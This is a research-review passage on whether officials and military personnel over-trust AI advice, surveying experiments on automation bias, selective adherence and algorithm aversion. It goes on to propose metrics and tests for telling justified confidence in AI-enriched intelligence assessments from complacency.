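*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of a real AI system that supports military targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many people fear. The aversion was greatest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and features that explained the system's output reduced it.

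This is important evidence against the simple view that soldiers defer to algorithms. It comes from a much larger military sample than the West Point study and from something close to a working system. But a person who declines a strike that would kill many civilians may trust the algorithm's identification of the target and still think the attack morally wrong. The effect of explanations is also ambiguous, since making people more willing to follow a system helps only when the system is right.

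*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports the opposite result from two simulations in which people identified threats and then received feedback from a robot. The feedback was random, yet it reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. People whose first answer was wrong were less confident in it and more inclined to reverse it. But here too, participants were more reluctant to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

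If ministers share that asymmetry, they will question an AI-enriched assessment that supports military action more closely than one that reports no sign of a threat. Complacency would then appear first in their response to reassuring assessments. This would fit the 2024 exercise, in which officials thought AI-enriched intelligence was not enough by itself to justify high-stakes action. However, nobody seems to have tested whether ministers share the asymmetry.

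*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes an older experiment on attributing guilt, which is closer to intelligence work than identifying aircraft is. Participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. None of those who worked without the AI's verdict chose person C. When others learned that an AI had named C, 35 per cent chose him, more than chose anyone else, though most still chose other people. Those who chose him explained that AI "does not lie" or could not be wrong.

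In all these tasks, the AI supplied a recommendation that people could accept or reject. The aircraft experiments could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related danger in targeting, where an AI-enabled workflow can narrow the options before a commander realises there was a choice to make. A minister who reads a finished assessment faces the same danger, because the document will not list the suspects that a classifier screened out.

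In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could also immediately see on the screen the evidence they needed to catch a mistake. Ministers seldom have such evidence in front of them, so they might follow wrong advice more often than these participants did.

### What senior officers say they trust

The people in these experiments were mostly junior or civilian. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, instead surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the United States will draw its generals and admirals. The survey took place in October 2023, and most of the officers were between 36 and 55 years old.

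Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the features of scenarios to measure how much each feature affects people's responses. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI-enabled military technology in a large war. The scenarios varied in nine respects, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the resulting casualties, and the regulation governing it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

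Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust was higher for intelligence collection than for strikes. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, lowering trust to 0.47 when they were highest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 over no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Whether adversaries had adopted the same technology made no difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

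These officers' trust varied with a system's stated performance and purpose, as justified confidence requires. They also had more trust in systems that an outside body regulated. This is consistent with the argument that an official can reasonably leave technical checks to others, but it does not show that regulation made the systems safer.

Lushenko's study has considerable limits. It measured the trust officers reported, and people may rely on a system they distrust. The scenarios also told officers the outcome, including the number of dead, which no minister knows when deciding. And although the study is about strategic decisions, the officers rated a technology that the army had used in the field and did not have to act on an AI-enriched judgement about another state's intentions.

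### Wargames with national security experts

Wargames are closer to how ministers decide because the players have to agree on a course of action. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with backgrounds in government, intelligence, the military or academic research formed 48 teams. They played advisers to the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan.

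In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The organisers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither difference had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended. In the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members, and the teams planned a response. Here, they chose differently depending on whether China wanted to escalate in the scenario.

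With about 24 teams on each side of the comparison, the game could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as 30 per cent of teams choosing an action in one group and 70 per cent in the other. A team might also have discussed the weapon's accuracy at length and still reached the same recommendation for other reasons. The result therefore does not establish that experts ignored information about accuracy, which would be worrying because such information makes up most of an expert briefing.

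Lamparth and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models could play the game as people do. They had three models, all now long out of date, simulate teams of players. GPT-3.5 matched how often the human teams chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 matched 10 and GPT-4o matched 9. The simulated players seldom disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what they did.

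The game did not measure reliance on AI advice, because the experts never received any. It does suggest that a government could not use these models to simulate how ministers would respond to a faulty assessment, since the models did not reproduce the arguments and differences in temperament that might lead one minister to object.

### Change over time

None of these experiments followed the same people long enough to see whether they checked less as they grew used to a system. The aircraft task lasted ten rounds, and the cadets typically finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. Participants learned the right answers only during practice, before any adviser appeared, so they had no track record on which to base justified confidence. They changed their answers more often in the later rounds, but those rounds were also harder, so the increase could reflect growing reliance, greater difficulty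 or both.

The curve in Horowitz and Kahn's results compares different people at one moment, so it does not show that each official will move from wariness through over-reliance to good judgement. Those with a strong background in AI in 2022 probably included many programmers, who may have been unusually sceptical of software long before they learned about AI. An official who uses a chatbot for three years will not necessarily become like them.

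The gap between the cadets and the public also cannot show a trend between 2022 and 2025, because the population studied changed along with the year. Lushenko says his data do not show how trust might change as AI matures. He cites research in which users began with high trust in AI and lost it as they saw the system underperform and make errors. Officials who lost trust in this way would ask for more assurance as they gained experience, the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues predicted.

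## Studies of working officials and intelligence analysts

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, probably in part because they were better at the task. Working officials know their own cases far better than most people know aircraft. In the studies so far, officials often keep their own view when a system contradicts it, but some may accept advice too easily when it agrees with them.

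### Civil servants and selective adherence

Selective adherence means following advice only when it fits one's expectations. An official who does this may often overrule a system and look independent-minded, even though the system's reliability has little influence on which advice the official accepts.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (*Just like I thought*, 2023) treat their work as a first experimental test of whether automation bias affects officials who decide individual cases. In the first experiment, 605 people received a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants gave the algorithm's prediction no more weight than the expert's. The second experiment,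 with 904 people, produced the same result and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment, there was again no sign of automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by relying on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the third experiment changed both the participants and the date, so the result may instead reflect other differences between civil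 servants and the public. If the scandal does explain the result, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal.

These experiments test for automation bias by checking whether people follow an algorithm more than they follow an expert, so someone who deferred too much to both would show no automation bias. The results still count against the idea that officials find advice especially persuasive because it comes from a machine.

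Judges' rulings provide some evidence from real decisions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite research on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. They also cite a study in which Maryland judges received sentencing recommendations containing human errors, and tended to follow those that were mistakenly lenient but discount those that were mistakenly harsh. Both patterns resemble selective adherence, though the Kentucky judges may have known things about defendants that the scores left out.

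Ministers could behave similarly. Suppose a foreign secretary already suspects a particular state of election interference. The secretary may accept a classifier's assessment without a briefing if it attributes the interference to that state, but may ask for a briefing if it attributes the interference to an ally. Requests for assurance would then depend on how welcome the output was. They could fall over several years because the systems had begun to produce the answers ministers expected, which would be neither justified confidence nor a general loss of vigilance.

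### Police officers and advice that confirms their judgement

Selten and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in professional judgement. In May 2021, police departments sent the team's online experiment to about 400 Dutch officers, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing). In each scenario, the officer chose between two places to wait for the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of them.

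The researchers had interviewed officers to learn which place they would choose by instinct. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the thieves to leave by motorway in a fast car, so they would wait near the motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place or the other one, and whether it gave a reason. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the averages for the 294 scenarios they completed.

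| Recommendation | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted the expected recommendations significantly more than the unexpected ones, while explanations made no significant difference. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust only advice that confirms what they already thought. That conclusion is too strong, because average trust in the unexpected advice was still above the midpoint of the scale and about 0.4 points below trust in the expected advice.

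The link between trust and behaviour was also weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds that an officer would follow the advice. At that rate, a gap of 0.4 points in trust would raise a 70 per cent chance of following the advice to only about 72 per cent. Officers may have rejected unexpected advice for reasons that the trust ratings did not capture.

Trusting advice more when it agrees with one's own view is not necessarily a bias either. Suppose an officer and a system each choose the right place 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 94 per cent of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). When they disagree, each is right half the time. The officer should therefore have much more confidence in advice that agrees. Because the experiment did not specify where the suspects went, it cannot show whether officers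 relied on the system too much or too little.

The calculation changes if the officer and the system tend to make the same mistakes. If they are always wrong together, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that they are right stays at 80 per cent. Selten and colleagues warn that AI systems often reproduce errors in the human decisions they learn from, and that officers will not correct an error that matches their own prejudice. An intelligence classifier trained on analysts' past attributions might have this problem. If the analysts had been too quick to blame one state, the classifier would probably repeat the error, and a minister could mistake the repetition for corroboration.

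Selten and colleagues also point out that AI is fairly new to front-line work, while automation bias mainly occurs in fields with a long history of highly reliable systems. The officers' caution in 2021 is therefore weak evidence about how they would behave after ten years with a system that rarely failed, and the same applies to the Dutch civil servants.

The result on explanations is only indirect evidence about expert briefings. The mock system gave a reason for each recommendation, which researchers call a local explanation. An expert briefing mostly provides a global explanation, which describes how the system works and where it generally goes wrong. Selten and colleagues did not test global explanations.

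*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a later experiment on predictive policing, compared text, visual and combined explanations among retired police officers and lay users. The combined format increased the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions, and none of the formats helped people reach an appropriate level of trust. A briefing that had the same effect on ministers would make them feel they needed fewer briefings without improving their decisions.

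### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

A technical fault allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study officials who received wrong advice in real cases. Staff on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores the risk in each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the investigation as mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

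The tool miscalculated some of its inputs, for instance recording a zero where the true figure was higher, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later calculated what the scores should have been. They examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All reports, before and after the tool arrived | about 45% |
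| Reports that a correct score would have marked mandatory, before the tool | 58% |
| The same kind of report, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Reports that the tool did mark mandatory | 66% |
| Reports that the tool marked mandatory by mistake | 57% |

The tool influenced the screeners, but they did not follow it blindly. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the reports it had wrongly marked mandatory, although each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. Supervisors may deserve some of the credit, since the figures show the office's decisions, not what each screener would have done alone.

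The remaining 57 per cent were not all mistakes, because a report just below the mandatory threshold still describes a family at high risk, and a screener might have investigated it without prompting. The study cannot show how many of these families received a visit only because of the false label.

Screeners did even better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they visited, and for 15 per cent of the other families they visited. This suggests that the screeners had recognised real danger, though nobody can know what visits would have revealed about the families they did not investigate.

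They were less successful with scores that were too high, which they discounted noticeably only in the top range. This may be because a frightening detail in a phone call can show that a low score is wrong, while the absence of such a detail is much weaker evidence that a high score is wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners did well partly because they could still consult the original records, which had the correct figures where the tool's were wrong. The screeners had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Both advantages helped with this fault because anyone who looked at the record could see that the tool had left something out. They would have helped less if the tool had drawn the wrong conclusion from the right facts.

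The screeners made up for the fault in individual cases, but they do not seem to have identified it. The tool gave only a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had also displayed the figures behind the score. They add that staff might instead have trusted those figures and stopped consulting the records, which would have made them more likely to miss children at risk. An organisation can therefore make good decisions for months while a system goes wrong, as long as people with other evidence keep correcting it. The system's apparent record will include the effect of those corrections, which will be lost if people stop making them.

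### Officials and language models

Most of this research predates the widespread use of chatbots, and recent work on language models seldom includes officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. A rate measured in hospitals may therefore not hold for officials in Whitehall.

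A language model can give a fluent argument for its answer, which is an important difference from the tools that the call screeners and police officers used. A score of 17, for example, comes with no argument. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that fluency and persuasiveness may worsen automation bias. It also includes a yearly count of reported incidents of over-reliance, drawn from 1,339 entries in a public database. The paper used three language models to determine which entries qualified, so the count depends on the output of the kind of system under study. Reports would also increase as more people used AI, even if each person relied on it no more than before.

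*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) finds that language models are overconfident and that people do not discount their advice enough. When a confident model agrees with a confident person, the answer can improve only a little, but the person becomes even more sure of it. The harm depends on how much the added confidence changes what the person does. A minister who would order the same modest inquiry at 70 or 90 per cent confidence loses little by being too sure, but one who would authorise sanctions only at 90 per cent could make a serious mistake.

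The Dutch studies suggest that experienced officials can resist advice they think is wrong, which is reassuring. The greater danger may come when they agree with a system, because a fluent confirmation makes them more confident and gives them less reason to ask for a briefing. No study found so far has tested this on officials who use a language model in their own work.

### Intelligence analysts

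There is even less public research on intelligence analysts, and much of it concerns what they need or prefer. In 2022 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, which later published the study by Hughes and colleagues, issued a report on human-machine teaming in intelligence analysis. The report set out requirements for developing trust in machine learning. Whether analysts trust a system is a separate question from whether they notice when it is wrong.

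*Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a plan to interview analysts at four American national laboratories. The interviewers would first ask how the analysts deal with uncertainty in their current work. They would then show the analysts outputs from foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, with the uncertainty expressed in different ways, and discuss how this might affect the analysts' trust. When the plan appeared in July 2025, it was still under ethical review and the interviews had not begun. No results appear to have been published since.

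Even when complete, the interviews will record what analysts think they would do, at a single point in time. The plan does not include giving analysts faulty output to see whether they catch it. For later work, Dreslin and Baweja propose a controlled experiment and a study that follows analysts' trust over time.

In a completed experiment with analysts, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) compared words with visual displays as ways of expressing uncertainty. Analysts were slightly more sensitive to differences between the words than between the displays, but they were inconsistent with every format. This matters for the British process, in which an analyst has to turn a system's statistical confidence into a yardstick term. If analysts interpret the same confidence level differently, their translation will add error that a record of the system's accuracy will not include.

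Dreslin and Baweja also review research from outside intelligence. Salimzadeh and colleagues (2024) found that when tasks were complex and uncertain, people relied more heavily on AI but were worse at judging when to rely on it. Their trust changed less than their behaviour did. Intelligence assessment is nearly always complex and uncertain, so asking analysts how much they trust a system might miss a rise in their reliance on it.

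Bedué and Fritzsche interviewed 12 expert decision-makers in various fields and report that certifying an AI system can raise novices' trust but may lower experts' trust if they regard the certificate as marketing. Twelve interviews are weak evidence, but if the pattern held for the accreditation programme that Hughes and colleagues propose, accreditation might reassure ministers without impressing analysts. Demand for assurance would then fall among ministers, who are the least able to judge what the accreditation is worth.

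More recent work on analysts proposes remedies. *Addressing uncertainty in LLM outputs for trust calibration* (2025), an exploratory design project, examines ways to show on screen the uncertainty in language-model summaries. This could help an analyst, but it would help a minister only if the finished assessment kept the warning. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, calls for training analysts in the basics of AI, rather than in the specialist skills needed to build or operate the tools, so that they can use AI outputs with confidence. It is sensible to leave those skills to specialists, but confidence is a questionable goal unless analysts also learn when to withhold it.

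No public experiment found so far has given working intelligence analysts faulty AI output and measured how much of it they caught. The argument that ministers can leave the checking to analysts therefore depends on analysts' ability to catch these errors, which nobody seems to have measured in public.

### Targeting in the 2026 war against Iran

War might provide better evidence than experiments because the errors are real. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues cites press coverage headlined "US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations". Here, "relying" means using AI to work faster, not over-relying on it, and the headline does not attribute any error to AI.

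An inquiry would have to show both that the system was wrong and that its users had contrary evidence available before it could attribute a mistaken strike to automation bias. An allegation that AI selected the wrong target addresses only the first point. The same strike could result from an outdated database entry or from a commander who allowed no time for verification. The conflicting accounts of the Patriot shootdowns show how hard the cause can be to establish, even years later.

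### Who sees the evidence, and who answers for the decision

The people in these studies work under very different conditions from ministers, as the following comparison shows. The entries describe typical cases.

| Role | Evidence available | When errors appear | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call screener | The phone call and the family's records | Soon, if a social worker visits; otherwise perhaps only after another call | The screener, with a supervisor for some refusals |
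| Police officer | Reports from the scene and local knowledge | Often the same day | The officer and the police force |
| Intelligence analyst | Source reports and sometimes the system's output | After months or years, if ever | The analyst and the organisation that approves the assessment |
| Minister | The finished assessment and advice from officials | After months or years, if ever | The minister, to Parliament and the public |

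The most important difference is probably access to evidence. The call screeners could overrule a wrong score because they had heard the call and could open the file. Ministers can seldom examine the evidence behind an assessment, but they do have knowledge of their own. A foreign secretary, for example, may have met the leader whose intentions the assessment describes. That knowledge could expose an error, but it could also encourage selective adherence.

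Accountability could either reduce ministers' over-trust or increase it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and they consider this important for experts in the public eye. Ministers are among the most exposed people of all. However, Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to refuse a mandatory investigation but not to proceed with one, so following the tool was easier. Ministers may also find it safer to accept an official assessment than to reject it.

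Officials' trust in AI may also depend on the type of question. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do. Intelligence involves both, so officials might be too ready to accept a classifier's finding about who ran a set of false accounts and too reluctant to accept its forecast of whether the same state will try again. A single measure of how much assurance they demand would not show either error.

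Nearly all of this research is about people who handle cases themselves. The small amount on intelligence is about people who produce analysis, and none of it follows a minister or senior official who acts on a finished assessment. There is hardly any public evidence about these senior consumers apart from the 2024 tabletop exercise, which tested attitudes to a fictitious system.

The research on producers still matters to ministers, who depend on producers to catch mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call screeners who joined after the tool arrived would do as well as those who had learned to work without it. The same question applies to analysts who have always worked from AI drafts. As experienced analysts retire, an intelligence organisation could become worse at catching errors even if no analyst grew careless. Ministers might not notice the change and so have no reason to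 start asking for briefings again.

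## What evidence would distinguish justified confidence from complacency

A government could log every request for an expert briefing and still not know whether its officials were asking about the right assessments. Suppose two offices each handle 100 AI-enriched assessments a year. In each office, 20 of these rest on weak AI output, perhaps because nobody has tested the classifier on the relevant language. Both offices used to ask for 80 briefings a year and now ask for 20.

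| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about the 20 weak assessments | 16 | 4 |
| Requests about the 80 sound assessments | 4 | 16 |
| Total requests | 20 | 20 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 20% |

The hit rate is the share of weak assessments that an office asks about, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones it asks about. Office A asks about most of the weak assessments and almost none of the sound ones. Office B asks about one in five of each kind, so it does no better than if it chose assessments at random.

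If each office used to spread its 80 requests evenly, 16 of them covered weak assessments. In that case, although the log shows the same fall in requests for both offices, office A has saved 60 briefings without losing any worth having, while office B has lost 12 of the 16 that were.

Psychologists combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, written d′, which describes how well someone tells one kind of case from another:

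d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Office A's sensitivity is about 2.5 and office B's is zero. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this approach, known as signal detection theory, to people who oversee AI.

An office can also become more reluctant to ask without losing sensitivity. Suppose it used to ask about 19 of the weak assessments and 61 of the sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.93. If it cuts its requests to 20 at the same sensitivity, it will ask about roughly 9 weak assessments and 11 sound ones. Its officials can still tell weak assessments from sound ones as well as before, but they now accept 11 weak assessments without asking, instead of one. Whether that is complacent depends on the stakes and the resources a briefing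 takes, as in the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile.

To calculate these rates, someone has to decide which assessments are weak. A technical reviewer could do so on the day each assessment goes out, using fixed criteria and without knowing who had asked for a briefing. A year's figures would still be rough. With 20 weak assessments, office A's true hit rate could plausibly be between 58 and 92 per cent, and office B's between 8 and 42 per cent. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish these two offices, but not to distinguish a hit rate of 80 per cent from one of 60 per cent.

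### Measuring whether people follow AI at the right times

An official can ask about the right assessment, hear a clear warning and ignore it, so the decisions also need a measure. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures for experiments in which people answer a question, receive the AI's advice and then answer again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

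RAIR = times the person switched to the right answer ÷ times the person was wrong and the advice was right

RSR = times the person kept the right answer ÷ times the person was right and the advice was wrong

A perfect score is 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice.

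In a test of the measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was deliberately wrong half the time. Showing some participants which words had influenced the AI raised RAIR, which measures acceptance of correct advice, from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent. RSR, which measures resistance to wrong advice, hardly changed (71.9 and 69.5 per cent). People who trusted the AI more accepted more of its correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice. If officials are similar, building their trust will raise RAIR but lower RSR.

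Experimenters should therefore report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, but people who saw examples also abandoned more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide such a weakness. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, although people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7 per cent) than without them (40.0 per cent).

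Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with advice does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Let CA be the number of cases in which the person is wrong at first and the advice is right, and IA the number in which the reverse is true. Provided that answers don't change where the two agree, the person with advice beats the AI if

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

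Schemmer and colleagues give only this condition. Beating the person alone requires another:

RAIR × CA > (1 − RSR) × IA

The participants failed the test because advice did not make them significantly more accurate than they were alone. The test is a harsh standard for a minister. An official who always followed a classifier that was right 99 per cent of the time would fail for only matching its accuracy, though few people would call that official complacent.

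Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They separate how often someone follows the AI from how well that person picks the occasions. The reliance level, γ, is the chance that a person follows the AI when the two disagree:

γ = Pr(person follows AI | AI and person disagree)

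They then calculate four average scores. R₀ is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. R is the score of the ideal decision-maker. Rm is the best score that anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did, and B is the real person's score. The difference Δ = R − R₀ is the most that combining the two sources could gain, and it serves as the unit for two kinds of loss:

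reliance loss = (R − Rm) ÷ Δ

discrimination loss = (Rm − B) ÷ Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, suppose an official and a classifier disagree on 20 yes-or-no questions. Ten are of a familiar type, and the classifier gets eight of them right. The other ten are of an unfamiliar type, and it gets only two right. The best policy is to follow the classifier only on the familiar questions, which gives 16 correct answers. Always following the classifier gives 10, as does always following the official.

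| Official's policy | RAIR | RSR | Correct answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow AI on familiar questions only | 80% | 80% | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Follow AI on a random half | 50% | 50% | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| Always follow AI | 100% | 0% | 10 | 100% | 0% |

An official who follows the AI classifier at random does as badly as one who always follows it. The first needs to learn which questions the classifier handles well, while the second needs to learn to overrule it at all.

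The same arithmetic works for the two offices if we replace following the AI with requesting a briefing. Suppose a briefing is worth 10 when the AI output is weak and nothing when it is sound, and subtract 2 for each briefing. The best policy is to request briefings on only the 20 weak assessments, which yields 160. Office A gets 120. Office B gets nothing, the same as if it requested briefings on every assessment or on none. Both offices request the ideal number of briefings, so neither has any reliance loss, but office A's discrimination loss is 25 per cent and office B's is 100 per cent.

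In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with AI advice, and the study blamed over-reliance for the points they lost. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people had followed the AI too often, but that correcting the rate would have gained them very little, because they lost most of those points by misjudging which questions to follow it on. The main calculation exaggerates the loss from misjudgement, since its ideal decision-maker in effect knows every answer, though Guo and colleagues say that a more cautious method supported their conclusions. A briefing that made officials warier of AI in general might therefore achieve less than one that told them where a particular system fails.

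Later work has filled some of the gaps. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, ten used simpler counts of over-reliance and under-reliance, and two used what Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, which also classifies cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Those cases matter for officials, who may be least critical when a system confirms what they already think. Other researchers have extended RAIR and RSR to cover correct advice with a wrong explanation.

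All these measures are easiest to apply to a classifier that predicts a single label, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* explains that much of the research concerns such systems. If an analyst edits an AI draft, keeping eleven sentences and rewriting four, an experimenter would have to score each judgement separately.

### Five tests

At least five tests should give different results for justified confidence and complacency. These predictions follow from the definitions of the two terms, and nobody appears to have published results from ministers for any of the tests.

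| Test | If confidence is justified | If officials are complacent |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of requests | Requests rise when the stakes are higher, the question is new or the model has changed | Requests stay low whatever changes |
| Seeded errors in exercises | Officials go on catching serious errors, with few false alarms | They catch fewer as they get used to the system |
| Stating the system's limits | Officials know what the system does badly and whether anyone has tested this version | They know only that it is "good" |
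| Scored track records | Requests fall after good scores, and fall less for systems that score badly | Requests fall equally fast whatever the scores |
| Randomly restored briefings | Decisions seldom change | Decisions often change, for good reasons |

An office can use its own records to examine the pattern of requests for assurance. The pattern is most revealing when a model is replaced, because the old model's record may no longer apply. If confidence is justified, requests should jump and then decline again as evidence about the new model comes in. This test requires that officials know about the replacement. If they don't, a flat rate of requests shows only that they weren't told. Requests that rise with the stakes are less informative, since officials may want a briefing mainly to protect themselves from blame if things go wrong.

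*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) illustrates well-placed confidence with experienced photographers, who leave automatic exposure on most of the time but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. An official who asks for a briefing only when a classifier is used on a new dialect is doing much the same. But an official who asks only when its output implicates an ally may just dislike the answer, so the analysis should also compare requests about welcome and unwelcome conclusions of equal technical quality.

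Planting errors in assessments tests officials' vigilance more directly, because the organisers know where the mistakes are. Officials should be able to recognise each error, such as a headline judgement that contradicts the confidence statement beneath it. The exercise also needs plenty of sound assessments, to identify officials who catch every error only because they challenge everything. A growing tendency to miss serious errors would be strong evidence of complacency, though missing a few minor ones would not prove it.

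Asking officials to state a system's limits takes only a few minutes. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures self-assessment as the number of answers people think they got right minus the number they actually got right. An interviewer could adapt this by asking an official how many of a classifier's last 20 scored judgements were correct. If the true number is 15, an answer of 18 indicates over-trust and an answer of 12 indicates distrust. Both answers are off by three, so the interviewer needs to record the direction of the error as well as its size. An official who leaves the technical checks to others may not know the figure, but should know whether those checks are up to date.

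Officials can know a limit without acting on it, so this test can expose ignorance but cannot establish good judgement. *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues, 2023) proposes that appropriate reliance depends on what people learn about the task as well as on their understanding of the AI. Asking officials how comfortable they feel would be a poor substitute for testing what they know. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice.

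Unlike the other tests, scored track records provide evidence about the system. Suppose one classifier has been right on 95 per cent of resolved questions and another on 75 per cent. If requests for briefings on both have halved over the same two years, officials are probably responding to familiarity with AI in general. The scores can justify officials' confidence only if officials received them before the requests fell.

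The last test is whether the briefings that officials declined would have made any difference. An office would choose some of those briefings at random, record what the officials intended to do, and then hold the briefings anyway. It would not withhold any briefing that somebody had requested. If 30 of these added briefings changed nothing, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 10 per cent by the rule of three, so the test would have to run for a long time. A panel would also have to judge whether each change was an improvement, since a briefing can frighten officials out of acting on sound intelligence. If nothing changed, the declined briefings may have been unnecessary, but it is also possible that the specialist was unclear, or that the officials heard a good reason for doubt and carried on regardless.

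A paper audit is a less demanding version. A specialist would examine a random sample of the assessments that nobody asked about and count the weak ones. In office A, 4 of the 80 are weak (5 per cent), and in office B, 16 are (20 per cent). If two larger offices had these rates, a sample of about 75 from each would have a good chance of revealing the difference, without taking up officials' time.

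### Objections from the way senior government works

Planting false intelligence in live reporting is dangerous because an official might act on it before anyone could withdraw it, or a colleague might copy it into another report, where it could survive for years. Officials who knew about the practice might also dismiss a genuine warning as a test. These risks are reason enough to confine seeded errors to exercises. Real errors discovered later can serve the same purpose, as the miscalculated scores in Allegheny County did, but researchers can't control when they occur.

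Senior officials are few, and the 2024 exercise had only 16. Researchers can get more from a small group by having each person judge many assessments, though judgements by the same person tend to resemble one another. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the total is worth only as much as this number of independent judgements:

effective number = total judgements ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

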